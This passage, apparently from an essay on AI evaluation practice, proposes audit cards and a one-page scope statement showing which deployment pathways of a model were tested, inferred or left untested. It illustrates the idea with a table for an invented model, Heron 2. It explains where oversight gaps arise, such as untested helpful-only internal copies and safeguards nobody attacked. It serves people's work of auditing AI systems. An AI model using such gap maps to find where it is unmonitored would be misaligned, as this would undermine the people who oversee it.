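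Evaluators also state on an audit card when the results stop being valid. They might give a date for repeating the test, or name a change that would make it out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the model. AISI suggests similar triggers for new tests, including new tools, a longer context window or the opening of a fine-tuning service. AISI also includes progress outside the company, because someone else may publish a better scaffold.

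Some of this already happens. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days with Astra followed AEF-1, a standard that asks evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, and Transluce plans to use the same standard at OpenAI. These disclosures describe one evaluator's work. A developer could add a short statement that covers every pathway it offers. Here is an invented one for an invented model, Heron 2, dated 1 December 2026:

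| Pathway | Status | Reason | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Tested | Experts attacked the release version for 20 working days with all filters on | 1 June 2027, or before any new tool |
| Coding agent | Tested, for tasks of up to eight hours | The tests used the scaffold that customers get | 1 March 2027, or before longer tasks |
| Heron 2 Max, which picks the best of eight answers | Capability inferred; safeguards untested | Capability tests allowed the ordinary model 16 attempts; nobody attacked the safeguards on Max | 15 January 2027; Max stays off sale until then |
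| Developer interface with customers' own tools | Inferred | The testers' scaffold beat every public one they tried | 1 March 2027, or when a public scaffold does better |
| Fine-tuning service | Untested | The testers ran out of time | 1 April 2027; the service stays closed until then |
| Other firms' products | Untested | The developer lacks the firms' data and instructions | 1 May 2027, with three volunteer firms |
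| Internal use of helpful-only copies | Untested | The alignment tests used only the ordinary version | 8 December 2026; no internet access until then |

The statement would fit on one page. The "inferred" rows are the best place for a reviewer to start, because each depends on an assumption that somebody can check. If a customer publishes a scaffold that beats the developer's, the inference about the developer interface no longer holds, whatever the date. The row for other firms' products is the most worrying, because it's the only untested pathway that the developer has opened without restriction. The developer may have good reasons for opening it, but it can't cite its tests to support that decision.

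In its scope statement, a developer can list only the deployment pathways it has thought of, and it may describe a weak inference as a strong one. A reviewer should therefore compare the statement with something the safety team didn't write, such as the company's price list. If the price list includes a product that the statement leaves out, the reviewer has found a gap without access to the model.
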